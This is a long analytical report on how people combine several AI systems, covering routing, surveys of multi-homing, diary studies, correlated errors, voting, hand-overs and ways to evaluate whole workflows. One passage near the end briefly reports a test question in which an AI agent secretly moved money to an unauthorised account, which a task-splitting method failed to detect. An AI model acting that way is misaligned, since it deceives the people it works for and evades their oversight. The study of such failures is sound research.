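People who use more than one system do so in at least five ways:

- Division by task: the manager drafts letters with one system and translates job adverts with another.
- Hand-over: one system lists the points a letter should make, and she pastes the list into a second system, which writes the letter.
- Parallel prompting: she puts the same question to several systems, then chooses one answer or combines them.
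- Cross-checking: she asks a second system to confirm or criticise what the first one wrote.
- Automatic routing: software decides which model handles each request, and she may not notice.

How a person divides work among AI systems affects how much she can learn from evaluations of single models. If she uses a different system for each task, she can look up findings about each one, provided they cover the task she gives it. If she passes one system's output to another, the second works on text from the first, whereas tests of the second system alone normally start from the researchers' own prompts. When she gives several systems the same prompt or has one check another's work, the outcome also depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. If software chooses the model for her, she may not know which model to look up.

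Companies often use routing to save money. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a paper on firms with several AI providers, cites two methods. FrugalGPT tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one only if the answer seems unreliable, with reported savings of up to 98%. RouteLLM uses data on which answers people prefer to learn which requests need the stronger model. It cut costs by 85% on one benchmark and 45% on another. Routing can also be a safeguard, as when an older model handles certain requests sent to Claude Fable 5.

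Surveys can't reliably measure model switches that users don't notice. Ipsos (2026) asked 1,032 American AI users how often a service had switched them to a less capable or slower version. Of these, 57% answered "never", 18% said it happened at least once or twice a month, and 25% weren't sure. Some of those who answered "never" may have missed a switch, and the question didn't cover switches to an equally good or better model.

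### How common multi-homing is

Two surveys from early 2026 covered American adults in general. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) and a companion chart, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), draw on one of them. The other is the Ipsos survey, which Epoch AI and Ipsos commissioned jointly.

Three more surveys covered only people who already used AI. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, recruited Americans through the online panel Prolific. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found their respondents mainly in Reddit groups about AI and productivity tools, and in professional networks. Zhang and Lee (2026), in *From Trait to Behavior*, questioned Chinese speakers in China and Korea, three quarters of them aged 18 to 30.

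| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Chatbots they "ever use" | About 2.4 per chatbot user |
| Ipsos | 2,021 US adults, March 2026 | AI services used in the past week | About 1.7 per AI user |
| Zou | 1,999 US users of AI assistants, June 2026 | Main service for each of six kinds of task | 43% named at least two |
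| Awan and colleagues | 170 AI users from 237 in the main sample, late 2025 | Models actively used in the past six months | 82.4% named at least two |
| Zhang and Lee | 393 users of generative tools | Number of tools they regularly use | 84.5% used at least two |

Pew did not publish the average of 2.4 chatbots per user, but it can be calculated from the two charts. The shares of adults who use each of seven chatbots, from 44% for ChatGPT to 3% for Character.ai, add up to 116%. Since 49% of adults use any chatbot, the average is 116 / 49, or about 2.4.

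An average doesn't show how many people use more than one chatbot. From Pew's shares alone, the proportion could be anywhere from 39% to 100% of chatbot users. It would be 39% if 19% of adults used both ChatGPT and Gemini, another 30% used only one of those two, and all users of the five smaller chatbots were among the 19%. The same calculation for the Ipsos survey gives a range of 14% to 70% of those who had used AI in the past week. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) offers the individual Ipsos answers for download, so readers can calculate the exact share for that survey.

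Even an exact count of people who "ever use" two chatbots would not show how many have multi-model workflows. Someone who tried Gemini twice last winter and someone who moves between Gemini and ChatGPT all day could give Pew the same answer. Asking about the past week would exclude the first person but still wouldn't show whether the second used both chatbots for the same piece of work. Most weekly users also do little with AI. In the Ipsos survey, 34% of them had used it on only one day, and 62% had done just one or two quick tasks on their busiest day.

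Some people counted as users of a second service never intended to use it. Ipsos asked Gemini users how they had accessed it and allowed several answers. Only 39% had opened Gemini's website or app, while 47% had seen an AI-generated summary above ordinary Google results. Among Meta AI users, 21% had gone to its website or app and 55% had used it in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and later sees an AI-generated summary in a Google search therefore counts as using two services.

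Zou's survey comes closer to measuring how people divide their work. Respondents had used an average of about 2.9 of the eight listed assistants in the past month, and four in five had tried a second one. But only 43% named different main services for different kinds of task. Zou, who works at the company Profound, calls this division by task intentional routing and distinguishes it from just trying several assistants.

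This measure captures little except how people divide work by task. If the personnel manager does everything with one system and has a second one check it, she would name the first system for every task and count as relying on one. Users also don't always choose how their tasks are divided. Microsoft's Copilot had roughly twice as large a share in work tasks as in personal ones, and only 28% of its paying users had bought the subscription themselves. Many of the others may use Copilot at work because their employer provides it.

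Awan and colleagues found much more use of multiple platforms, with only 17.6% of respondents using just one. That percentage is based on the 170 people who gave complete data, not all 237 in the main sample. However, the paper uses the full sample for ChatGPT's share, which it gives as 158 out of 237, or 66.7%. Respondents reported 481 uses of a platform in all, and dividing that by 170 gives the paper's average of 2.83 platforms per person. The other 67 people therefore seem to have named no platform, in which case 93% of those who answered had used ChatGPT.

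Zhang and Lee asked an even broader question, which covered tools that generate images and video as well as text. A quarter of their respondents regularly used six or more tools. A design student could use a chatbot, an image generator and a video tool without any two of them competing.

### Why the surveys cannot be pooled

Zou's 43% and the 82.4% from Awan and colleagues measure different things. One survey asked about main services for particular tasks, and the other about any active use in six months. Their average weighted by sample size, 46%, doesn't estimate either one. The time period also affects the result. Someone who opens a second chatbot once a month would count as a multi-homer in a survey about the past six months, but only about one time in four in a survey about the past week.

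The surveys' respondents differ as much as their questions. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, almost 80% of respondents used AI daily or almost daily, and 28% were software developers. In the Ipsos survey, 16% of weekly users had used AI on six or seven days. A larger sample from Reddit would give a more precise estimate of such enthusiasts' habits, but it would not be a better guide to other users. Awan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to active, engaged users.

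Estimates of which AI service people mainly use depend on the population the results are weighted to match. Zou weighted the results to match Americans who use AI, because young and highly educated people are overrepresented among AI users. Weighting the same answers to match all American adults would have lowered the share of people whose main service is ChatGPT from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's share from 25% to 31%.

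A few careless answers can also distort the figures for small services. Epoch AI and Ipsos included an invented service, "Clarity AI", in their list. In the March survey, Epoch AI removed 25 respondents who claimed to use it or subscribe to it. They made up about 1% of the sample, when only 3% of adults reported using Claude. Comparisons over time also need care, because Epoch AI changed several questions when it began a monthly survey in October 2026 and warned that the new wording could affect the answers.

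Surveys by companies and the trade press add little. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026) reports an average of 4.2 chatbots per person, but this includes chatbots that people no longer use. People used an average of 1.8 daily, and the median was one. Inflection develops AI itself, and it thinks that paying respondents $6.75 led the survey to undercount professional use.

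PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* concludes from a survey of 840 people that most users seem to start with one platform and stop there. Yet 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Copilot, so at least 31% had used two or more of these, and the share could be well over half.

### What people do with a second system

In *One Is Not Enough*, a study from the South Korean university KAIST, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people aged 23 to 29 keep a diary for four days. Each time they used a model, participants noted which one they chose, why, what they asked and how satisfied they were. The researchers collected 129 entries and then interviewed each person for about half an hour.

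All ten people had a primary model for their main tasks and used secondary models when they needed something else. Four used the same primary model at work and in private life, three used a primary model only for work, and three had different primary models for work and private life. One of the last three, a computer science student, asked a fast version of Gemini casual questions but used GPT-5.2 for work, because the time he spent correcting a cheaper model's mistakes outweighed the savings in fees.

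Five participants handed work from one model to another. One brainstormed ideas for an application essay with ChatGPT, then had Claude polish the style. Four cross-checked information that had to be reliable, usually by asking one other model. One of them went further. She pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and took that evidence back to ChatGPT to ask whether it was correct. Another told ChatGPT what Claude thought and asked for its opinion, hoping that the two would debate and reach a compromise. (Whether such checks catch mistakes is a separate question.)

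One participant switched between modes within a single service, using Gemini's "Thinking" mode when the logic mattered and its "Fast" mode to change a word in the result. A survey that counts services would not record this switching, even if the two modes gave answers of very different quality.

People also combined tools in the early months of generative AI. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. One person who trained staff in the power sector relied on Bing for slides that needed pictures and diagrams. Others used Bing Chat or Google for current information, because ChatGPT then had no information from after September 2021.

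A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three tools and compared the answers. The power-sector trainer also prompted several tools, kept what their answers had in common and adapted the rest for the trainees. Using several tools added work, since someone had to decide which parts of the answers to keep. Several people preferred to rely on sources other than chatbots for facts. At a law firm, a librarian checked legislation against the official gazette, and a partner told staff to treat AI only as a starting point and return to the statutes.

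The list of participants shows that "several AI tools" can be a loose description. It names only ChatGPT for seven of the 27 participants. At least twelve used two or more general chatbots, but seven of those worked at the same law firm. Many of the others are listed with ChatGPT and an image generator such as Midjourney, which does a job that ChatGPT's text could not. The list may also be incomplete, since its only financial consultant is listed with ChatGPT alone but described prompting three tools.

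Like a test of one model, a study of ten people can prove that something happens. The KAIST diaries show that some people use one model to check another and what steps they take, but not how common this is. Pyo and colleagues admitted only people who regularly used at least two services and had experience of combining them, so it was expected that all ten would have a secondary model. Other figures from this sample, such as the four people out of ten who cross-checked, can't be used as estimates for other users either.

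Abdulhamid and colleagues required regular use of only one tool, so their sample includes people who used only ChatGPT. But they recruited through LinkedIn, WhatsApp groups, professional associations and personal referrals, and they say their results are not estimates of adoption. Some of the reasons their participants gave are also weaker now that chatbots can search the web. The interviews are still good evidence that people compare tools when they are accountable to a client for the result.

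### Why people switch and why they stay

The most obvious reason to switch systems is that another one seems better at the task. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main service for 7% of users overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%. People who mainly used Claude were also the most likely to name another service for some tasks (51%), while those who mainly used Gemini were the least likely (38%).

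People may choose a system without testing which is better. In the KAIST study, one participant switched when a new model scored higher on coding benchmarks, while another relied on what AI researchers recommended on LinkedIn. Three participants had formed a lasting preference from a first impression. One of them still trusted Claude for writing because it had once seemed calm and concise compared with ChatGPT, which seemed showy. Since models change every few months, such a preference can easily persist after the version it was based on has been replaced.

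Curiosity may also matter. Zhang and Lee found that people who like novelty tended to see AI tools as complementary, and that people who expected to learn something new from combining tools were more inclined to combine them. They surveyed people only once and measured intentions, so the results don't show that liking novelty causes people to use more tools.

Awan and colleagues conclude from the large number of people who use several services that switching costs are negligible. But they did not ask respondents what it takes to move work from one service to another. The KAIST participants found this laborious, because a new model has no information about the user or the task. Four of the ten sometimes stayed with a familiar model for this reason. A wildlife photographer kept using Gemini for his hobby because it already had information about his interest in birds, and "taming" Claude could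 have taken a whole day.

Both accounts can be right. Asking a second chatbot a new question takes almost no effort, but moving half-finished work to it means explaining the goal, the constraints and the earlier attempts again. People may therefore divide work by task more often than they hand it over partway through, although none of the five surveys compared the two.

People may also stay with a model because they blame themselves for a poor answer. Three KAIST participants reworded their prompts before they considered another model, and one compared a dissatisfied user to a bad driver who complains about the car. Rewording first can keep people from noticing a real weakness in the model, though it can also spare them a pointless switch.

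Using many systems may also be a sign of dissatisfaction. Awan and colleagues found that among the 45 Claude users who rated their satisfaction, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude (a correlation of −0.39). They may have been looking for a replacement rather than a useful combination. The correlation was much weaker and not statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini, so the result for Claude needs confirmation in a larger sample.

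Firms also seem reluctant to leave a provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites a finding that 11% of corporate teams switched providers within a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used, and infers that firms add providers instead of replacing them. The figures show that replacement is rare, but not that firms add providers, because a firm can upgrade to a newer model without adding a provider.

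### What a single company's logs leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of how people use their models, based on conversations with their own services. Conversation logs cover far more people than surveys do, and they record what users typed instead of what they remember. But a company's logs contain only the part of a person's work done in its own products.

Suppose the personnel manager drafts 100 letters with the first company's system, has the second company's system check them, and corrects 15 invented rulings by hand. The first company's logs contain 100 requests for a letter and no sign that anyone checked the drafts, so an analyst might conclude that she was satisfied with them or trusted them too much. The second company's logs contain 100 letters of unknown origin and a list of suspected mistakes. Neither company can tell from its own logs which letters she sent.

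Counting conversations also gives the heaviest users the most weight. If one person has 50 conversations in a week and 50 other people have one each, half the conversations come from one person out of 51. A company can correct for this by counting accounts, but the same person may have one account at work and another at home, or use the service without logging in.

In an Ipsos survey of 373 people who used AI for work to a substantial extent, half had used only a personal subscription or no subscription, and another 11% had combined personal services with their employer's. Employers' records would therefore also miss some or all of the AI use of about six in ten of these people.

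Tracking companies' figures on which services people use are weak evidence of how people divide work among them. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google, based on data from the analytics company Similarweb. This shows that people who use ChatGPT haven't given up Google, but not that they use one to check the other. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that churn, the share of users an app loses, was 25% for ChatGPT and 36% for Claude, based on data from the app-tracking company Apptopia. Someone who stops opening an app may have moved to a competitor or to the same company's website.

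The best-known data covering multiple providers come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, describes a "multi-model ecosystem" in which no single model serves every purpose. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell but use of rival models showed no obvious change, so most of the visible switching was from one Claude version to the next.

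Fradkin also found "substantial multi-homing" in four popular apps, two for programming and two for chatting with fictional characters. Each app sent requests to several models. But the data are totals for each app, not for each person. If half of an app's 1,000 users always chose Claude and the other half always chose Gemini, the totals would look the same as if all 1,000 divided their work equally between the two. Some of the mixture may not reflect users' choices, since OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model to use when the first is unavailable.

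OpenRouter's data have a selection bias at least as strong as that in a company's logs, though of a different kind. Fradkin acknowledges that OpenRouter has no data on people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly, and that a disproportionate share of its traffic comes from programming and character apps. The personnel manager's letters would not appear in OpenRouter's data because she uses the two companies' own products.

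## Evaluating work done with several systems

Neither company's logs show how good the personnel manager's finished letters are. Test scores for her two systems don't show it either, because they don't measure how she divides the work or how the systems' mistakes combine.

### Dividing tasks between two models

Suppose model X does 90% of writing tasks well but only 60% of coding tasks, while model Y does 70% of the writing and 85% of the code well. Someone with equal amounts of both could use the two models in any of these ways:

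| Use of the models | Writing | Code | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for everything | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Y for everything | 70% | 85% | 77.5% |
| The better model for each task | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| The worse model for each task | 70% | 60% | 65% |

An evaluation of X and Y would report averages of 75% and 77.5%. Neither describes a person who uses both models, whose result could be anywhere from 65% to 87.5%. If this person picks the better model with probability q, the percentage of tasks done well is:

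65 + 22.5 × q

Tossing a coin for each task gives 76.25%, slightly worse than using Y for everything. Dividing the work is therefore better than using Y alone only for people who choose correctly more than about 56% of the time.

The possible gain also depends on the mix of tasks. With four times as much writing as code, 84% of the work would be done well using X alone and 89% with a perfect division of tasks, a gain of five points instead of ten. Readers can do this calculation themselves only if an evaluation reports a score for each kind of task, not just the average.

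### How well people judge what a model can do

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, but users give different models different questions, depending on what they think each can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this can reverse a benchmark's ranking. Suppose a narrow model can do only arithmetic, while a broader model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The broader model is at least as good on every question. But a user who notices the narrow model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will make no mistakes. If the same user decides that the broader model is good at mathematics in general, they will also give it single-variable calculus questions, which it will get wrong.

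To learn how people form such beliefs, the researchers used an online survey to ask participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. When they did, they could be badly wrong. People who saw a model track players' positions in a football match became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical problem, but Llama-2 70B solved the first problem and failed the second.

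Vafa and colleagues also concluded that more capable models can do worse when mistakes matter much more than correct answers. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's beliefs from the survey data, and compared its predictions with eight models' actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569, and Alpaca 7B did worst, with 0.466. For a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure its answer is right, Alpaca scored highest, with 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, with 0.379.

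This result does not show that a cautious user would be better off with Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, a mistake counts 99 times as much as a correct answer, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. The researchers also adjusted the scale for how many questions each model gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes barely raises GPT-4's score. The scores show that people were about one percentage point less suspicious of GPT-4's mistakes than of Alpaca's.

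MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that people were much better at generalising about other people than about language models. Someone who can do calculus can almost always do arithmetic, but the same inference is less safe for a model. Rambachan thought people might get better at generalising about models as they gained experience with them.

Other studies give limited support for that hope. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and they did not fully learn which agent was good at what. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people tend to assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants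 predicted how a chatbot would behave, and their predictions got worse after they talked to it for ten minutes. However, ten minutes is not much experience, and the predictions were about the chatbot's behaviour, not whether its answers were correct.

Assuming that a model good at one task will also be good at others helps to tell strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't help to divide work between two models, because that depends only on how their strengths differ.

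However, people don't trust a system equally for every task. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 students use one AI agent for five tasks. Their average trust was 3.10 for drafting an email and between 3.85 and 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. They also wanted to approve the agent's actions far more often for the email. The students seem to have judged the tasks by what could go wrong, which is sensible but doesn't require knowing where the agent is most likely to fail.

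### Help with choosing

Many people never choose between models. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that use of reasoning models had risen after the launch of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning by itself. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) takes this as a sign that few people had used the old menu to pick a stronger model, though limits on free accounts may also have played a part.

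Asking models whether they will succeed at a task is not a reliable way to choose between them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident in its predictions. Most could still distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail better than chance, so their predictions have some use for ranking tasks by difficulty. They are less useful for comparing two models, because one may be more overconfident than the other.

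Software that assigns tasks to models can also choose badly. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (2025) examined systems in which a language model picks a specialised model for each job. The language model tended to pick those with the most "likes" on Hugging Face, even when others performed better, and it still chose badly when the researchers removed the likes. The choice sometimes made little difference to accuracy but a large difference to energy use. Among image-captioning models, the most accurate scored 0.320, while another scored 0.315 and used about a ninth of the energy.

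A different approach is to learn what each user values. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, developed a method that shows a user answers from two models at a time, asks which is better, and uses the replies to choose the next pair. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) proposes scoring models on several qualities and weighting the scores by what matters to each user, so rankings can differ between users. Both methods suit qualities that users can judge, such as tone, but they can't help the manager avoid invented rulings that she fails to notice.

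### What agreement between two models is worth

People who ask a second model to check the first usually take agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Agreement is weaker evidence the more often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of questions wrong and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. Both are right on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. They therefore agree on 81.6% of questions, and the share of agreed answers that are wrong is:

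0.6 / 81.6 = 0.7%

Now suppose that B is wrong in half the cases where A is. Both are then wrong on 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%. Both are right on 100 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 85%, where the 5 corrects for counting the joint errors twice. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is:

3 / 88 = 3.4%

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | B wrong in half the cases where A is |
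|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 | 30 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 20 |
| Agreed answers | 816 | 880 |

In both cases, an answer the two models agree on is less likely to be wrong than a single model's answer, but it is nearly five times as likely to be wrong when their errors are related as when they are unrelated. Related errors also make the models agree more often, so a user might feel more reassured even though the agreement is less reliable. Each model is 90% accurate in both cases, so a reader can't tell from their test scores which column applies.

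The user also has to settle the cases where the models disagree. If she picks between their answers at random, 100 of the 1,000 final answers will be wrong in either column, the same as with one model. If she recognises the right answer in nine out of ten cases where only one model has it, 28 final answers will be wrong with independent errors and 60 with related ones. The benefit of a second model therefore depends both on how well she can choose between answers and on how closely the models' errors are related.

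*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined how teams chose between answers when they answered questions with help from two AI systems. The analysis covered cases where the teams had a real choice and at least one answer was correct. Excluding cases where teams adopted an answer that both systems agreed on, teams relied on their own knowledge of the subject 75.2% of the time and were right in 90.9% of those cases. They were right 83.3% of the time when they relied on a system's explanation and 54.5% of the time when they relied on its confidence. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since people are more likely to rely on a system's confidence when they don't know the subject. The 54.5% figure is also imprecise because teams used confidence in only 3.6% of cases.

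The calculation assumes that A and B answer separately. The manager instead pastes a finished draft into her checking system, which might adopt the draft's mistakes or notice errors it would have made itself. To evaluate this kind of check, researchers need to know how many faults it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose 15 of 100 drafts contain an invented ruling. If the checker flags 10 of them and also flags 10% of the other 85, the manager gets 18 or 19 warnings, of which only 10 are justified. She may start to ignore the warnings, and the checker would then help her little even if its detection rate is good.

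### Averages and votes

People can also combine more than two models by averaging their answers or taking a vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the study that found closely related forecasting errors in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, allows an estimate of what averaging would gain. The models gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If the errors were of similar size, the formula for the effective number of models shows how many independent forecasts the three were worth:

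3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

(The paper gives 1.3.) Averaging the three would reduce the error variance by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

Averaging the three models' forecasts would have helped a little, even though the paper calls the models "a single oracle with noise". Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Claude had the best score of the three, 0.161. The published scores, biases and correlations imply that the averaged forecasts would have scored about 0.150. Metaculus users collectively scored 0.084, which is far better. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a shared bias that combining their forecasts can't remove.

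The models in the study are old, and the events they were asked to forecast had already happened. Their training data may have included some of the outcomes, but the correlation was almost the same (0.78) without the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The answer chosen by the most models was correct 84.3% of the time, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct 90.5%. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help, because the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

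That conclusion depends on what the vote is compared with. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and about ten points better than the average model, which got 74.6% right. It also gave the weakest model, which got 57.7% right, as much influence as Gemini. Someone who knows that Gemini is the best at Colombian law is better off using Gemini, but someone who doesn't know which model is best would probably do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

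At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. But each question had only four options, so 15 random guesses would include the right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the questions. The figure therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the models collectively "know" the answers. It is also no evidence that a better way of combining the models could get close to 98%.

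The models had to answer without web search, and only about half of the legal norms they cited in free-text answers were correct. A second model without search is therefore a poor way to verify a citation, and the manager would do better to look the ruling up in a legal database.

### When combining models helps

*You're Hired* (2026) compares several ways of combining models on the same tests. The table shows the results for teams whose members the researchers chose by their individual scores. GSM8K contains math word problems, TQA is a question-answering test, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

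| Method | GSM8K | TQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 65.6% | 59.3% | 47.0% |
| Sending each prompt to one of the models | 62.8% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Having several models refine the answer | 60.2% | 50.2% | 36.1% |
| Merging the models' weights | 31.4% | 63.9% | 46.4% |
| Ranking the answers and fusing the best (LLM-Blender) | 73.9% | 51.9% | 47.0% |

Of the twelve combinations, two beat the best single model, one tied with it and nine did worse, although a few of these differences are within the margin of error. LLM-Blender gained eight points on the mathematical problems (GSM8K) and lost seven on TQA. Merging the weights gained on TQA but lost more than half of the correct answers on GSM8K. Any claim that combining models helps therefore has to specify the method and the task.

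The best individual models did not always make the best team. With LLM-Blender, teams chosen at random averaged 53.8% on the programming tasks, compared with 47.0% for the team of top scorers. The random teams' results varied a lot, so the difference may partly be luck. Another possible explanation is that the top scorers tended to solve the same tasks, so a weaker model that solved different ones could add more than another top scorer.

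These results and the studies of forecasting and law suggest why some combinations help. Averaging probabilities or other numbers partly cancels errors in opposite directions, even if nobody knows which model is closer to the truth. Answers to multiple-choice questions can't be averaged, so a combination beats the best model only if another model is right where the best one is wrong and the method selects the right answer. A vote selects it only if more models give the right answer than share any one wrong answer. A method that can test the candidate answers, for example by running a program, doesn't need a majority. Combining models should therefore help most when their errors differ, their accuracy is similar, and a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce.

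### What goes wrong at a hand-over

When a user moves work from one system to another, the second system gets only what the user gives it. Users who have to explain their goals and constraints again, like some participants in the diary study by Pyo and colleagues, may forget one. Suppose the manager tells one system that an employee is on parental leave and asks it for a list of points for a letter. If the list doesn't mention the leave and she pastes only the list into a second system, the letter may set a deadline that the employee is entitled to ignore. Testing each system alone would not detect this problem.

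Pyo and colleagues propose a portable "task card" that records goals, constraints and earlier output, so the user can give it to the next model. They have not tested whether the card would reduce errors. It would at least make the user write down the constraints once, but if the card omitted one, every later model would work without it.

The receiving system may also inherit mistakes. For a simple two-step workflow, the chance of a good result is:

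a × s + (1 − a) × r

When a second system works from a first system's output, the chance of a good result is as + (1 − a)r, where a is the chance that the first system's output is sound, s is the chance that the second system does well with sound material, and r is the chance that it repairs faulty material. If a is 85%, s is 95% and r is 10%, the result is good 82% of the time. Raising r to 60% would bring this to 90%. A normal benchmark for the second system measures something like s and provides almost no information about r, because its questions rarely contain another model's mistakes.

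Dividing a task can also hide information that is visible only in the whole task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a method that split questions into subtasks and distributed them between people and an AI system. On hard science questions from GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%, below the AI system's 33.3%. The 8.3% represents one correct answer out of about 12, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. The failed questions required people to consider several expert-level constraints at once.

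The method also got every question about deception wrong. In one, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The method produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. The AI system answered them all with high confidence, so no person saw any of them. This method divided the work between people and one AI system, but splitting work among several AI systems could cause the same problem.

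### Saving effort when people combine answers

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built LLMartini to reduce the work of comparing and combining several models' answers. The tool sends a prompt to up to four models, divides their answers into sections with similar content, merges the parts where the answers agree, and uses colour to show where they differ. Users can switch between versions, hide passages and edit the result.

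To test LLMartini, the team had 18 people complete 12 tasks with it and 12 by switching between the models' own apps or browser tabs. Half the participants used LLMartini first. Tasks took an average of 2.59 minutes with LLMartini and 3.40 minutes with manual switching. On scales up to 100, participants rated their workload lower with LLMartini (40.58 versus 59.66) and its usability higher (75.56 versus 49.72).

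These results are good evidence that LLMartini makes combining several models' answers less work. They don't show that combining answers is worthwhile, because nobody in the experiment worked with a single model. A participant using one model might have finished in less than 2.59 minutes with an equally good answer. The times also exclude the wait for the models' responses, which matters more when a tool queries several models.

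The researchers also did not have independent judges score the finished work. A task ended when the participant considered the result acceptable, and participants rated their own performance about the same with both methods. Participants noticed that the tool could drop details when it merged long texts, so it may have made some answers worse. Some went back to the original answers to check, which used up part of the time saved.

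LLMartini leaves merged passages unhighlighted, partly to indicate that they are reliable, and some participants judged information by whether several models had produced it. Relying on agreement is reasonable if the models' errors are independent. But if all four models have learned the same misconception, LLMartini will present it as a consensus, and its coloured highlights will draw the user's attention to other parts of the text. An evaluation could test this by including questions that the models are known to get wrong in the same way.

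### Four designs for evaluating the whole workflow

To judge how good the combined work is, researchers have to score the finished product and compare it with what the same people or models would have produced otherwise. They can do this in at least four ways.

| Design | Unit of analysis | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multi-model pipeline | One task, from prompt to final output | The same tasks done by the best single model | Nobody chooses models, rewords prompts or rejects answers as users do |
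| Replay of real work | One recorded piece of work | The same record with one model or step changed | The user might have reacted differently to the changed output |
| Randomised trial | One person, or one period of a person's work | People with one system and people with several | It is slow and expensive, and the systems may change before it ends |
| Diary with outcome measures | One finished piece of work, grouped by person | The same person's work with one system and with several | People may use a second system mainly for difficult work |

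Fixed pipelines are the easiest to repeat, and researchers can swap one component at a time to find out what it contributes. *You're Hired* uses this design. The comparison should include the best single model with the same amount of computing power, for example by letting it answer several times or check its own draft. Otherwise, a pipeline that uses four times as much computing power may appear better just because it does more work. Safety tests of single models can also miss harms that arise only when people or software combine models.

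**Replays** start from records of what people did. Researchers could take 100 of the manager's letters, with her prompts, both systems' answers and her final versions, and rerun the check with a different model. She would have to provide this material, since each company has only the exchanges with its own system. A replay works best for the last step in a workflow, because no later step depends on the result. If researchers replaced the drafting model, the new draft might lead her to ask a different follow-up question, and they couldn't tell from the record what she would ask.

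Randomised trials can best show whether access to several systems improves people's work, because chance, not the user, decides who gets access. But if the group with several systems writes better letters, it may be because they spent more time on them. A third group that uses one system and spends the same extra time on checking would help to separate the effect of having several systems from the effect of spending more time.

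The number of participants matters more than the number of letters. Suppose 40 people write ten letters each, and the quality of one person's letters has a correlation of 0.3. The formula for related models applies here too:

400 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 108

The 400 letters give about as much information on average quality as 108 letters by 108 different people. LLMartini's experiment avoids part of this problem because each participant used both methods, so differences between people largely cancel out. However, participants may carry over habits or knowledge from one method to the other.

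Diaries cover the widest range of real work. Pyo and colleagues' diaries recorded satisfaction but not the quality of the results. Satisfaction is a poor substitute here because the manager will be satisfied with a letter that cites an invented ruling until somebody notices the error. Researchers could collect the finished letters and have a lawyer count the faults without knowing which systems produced them.

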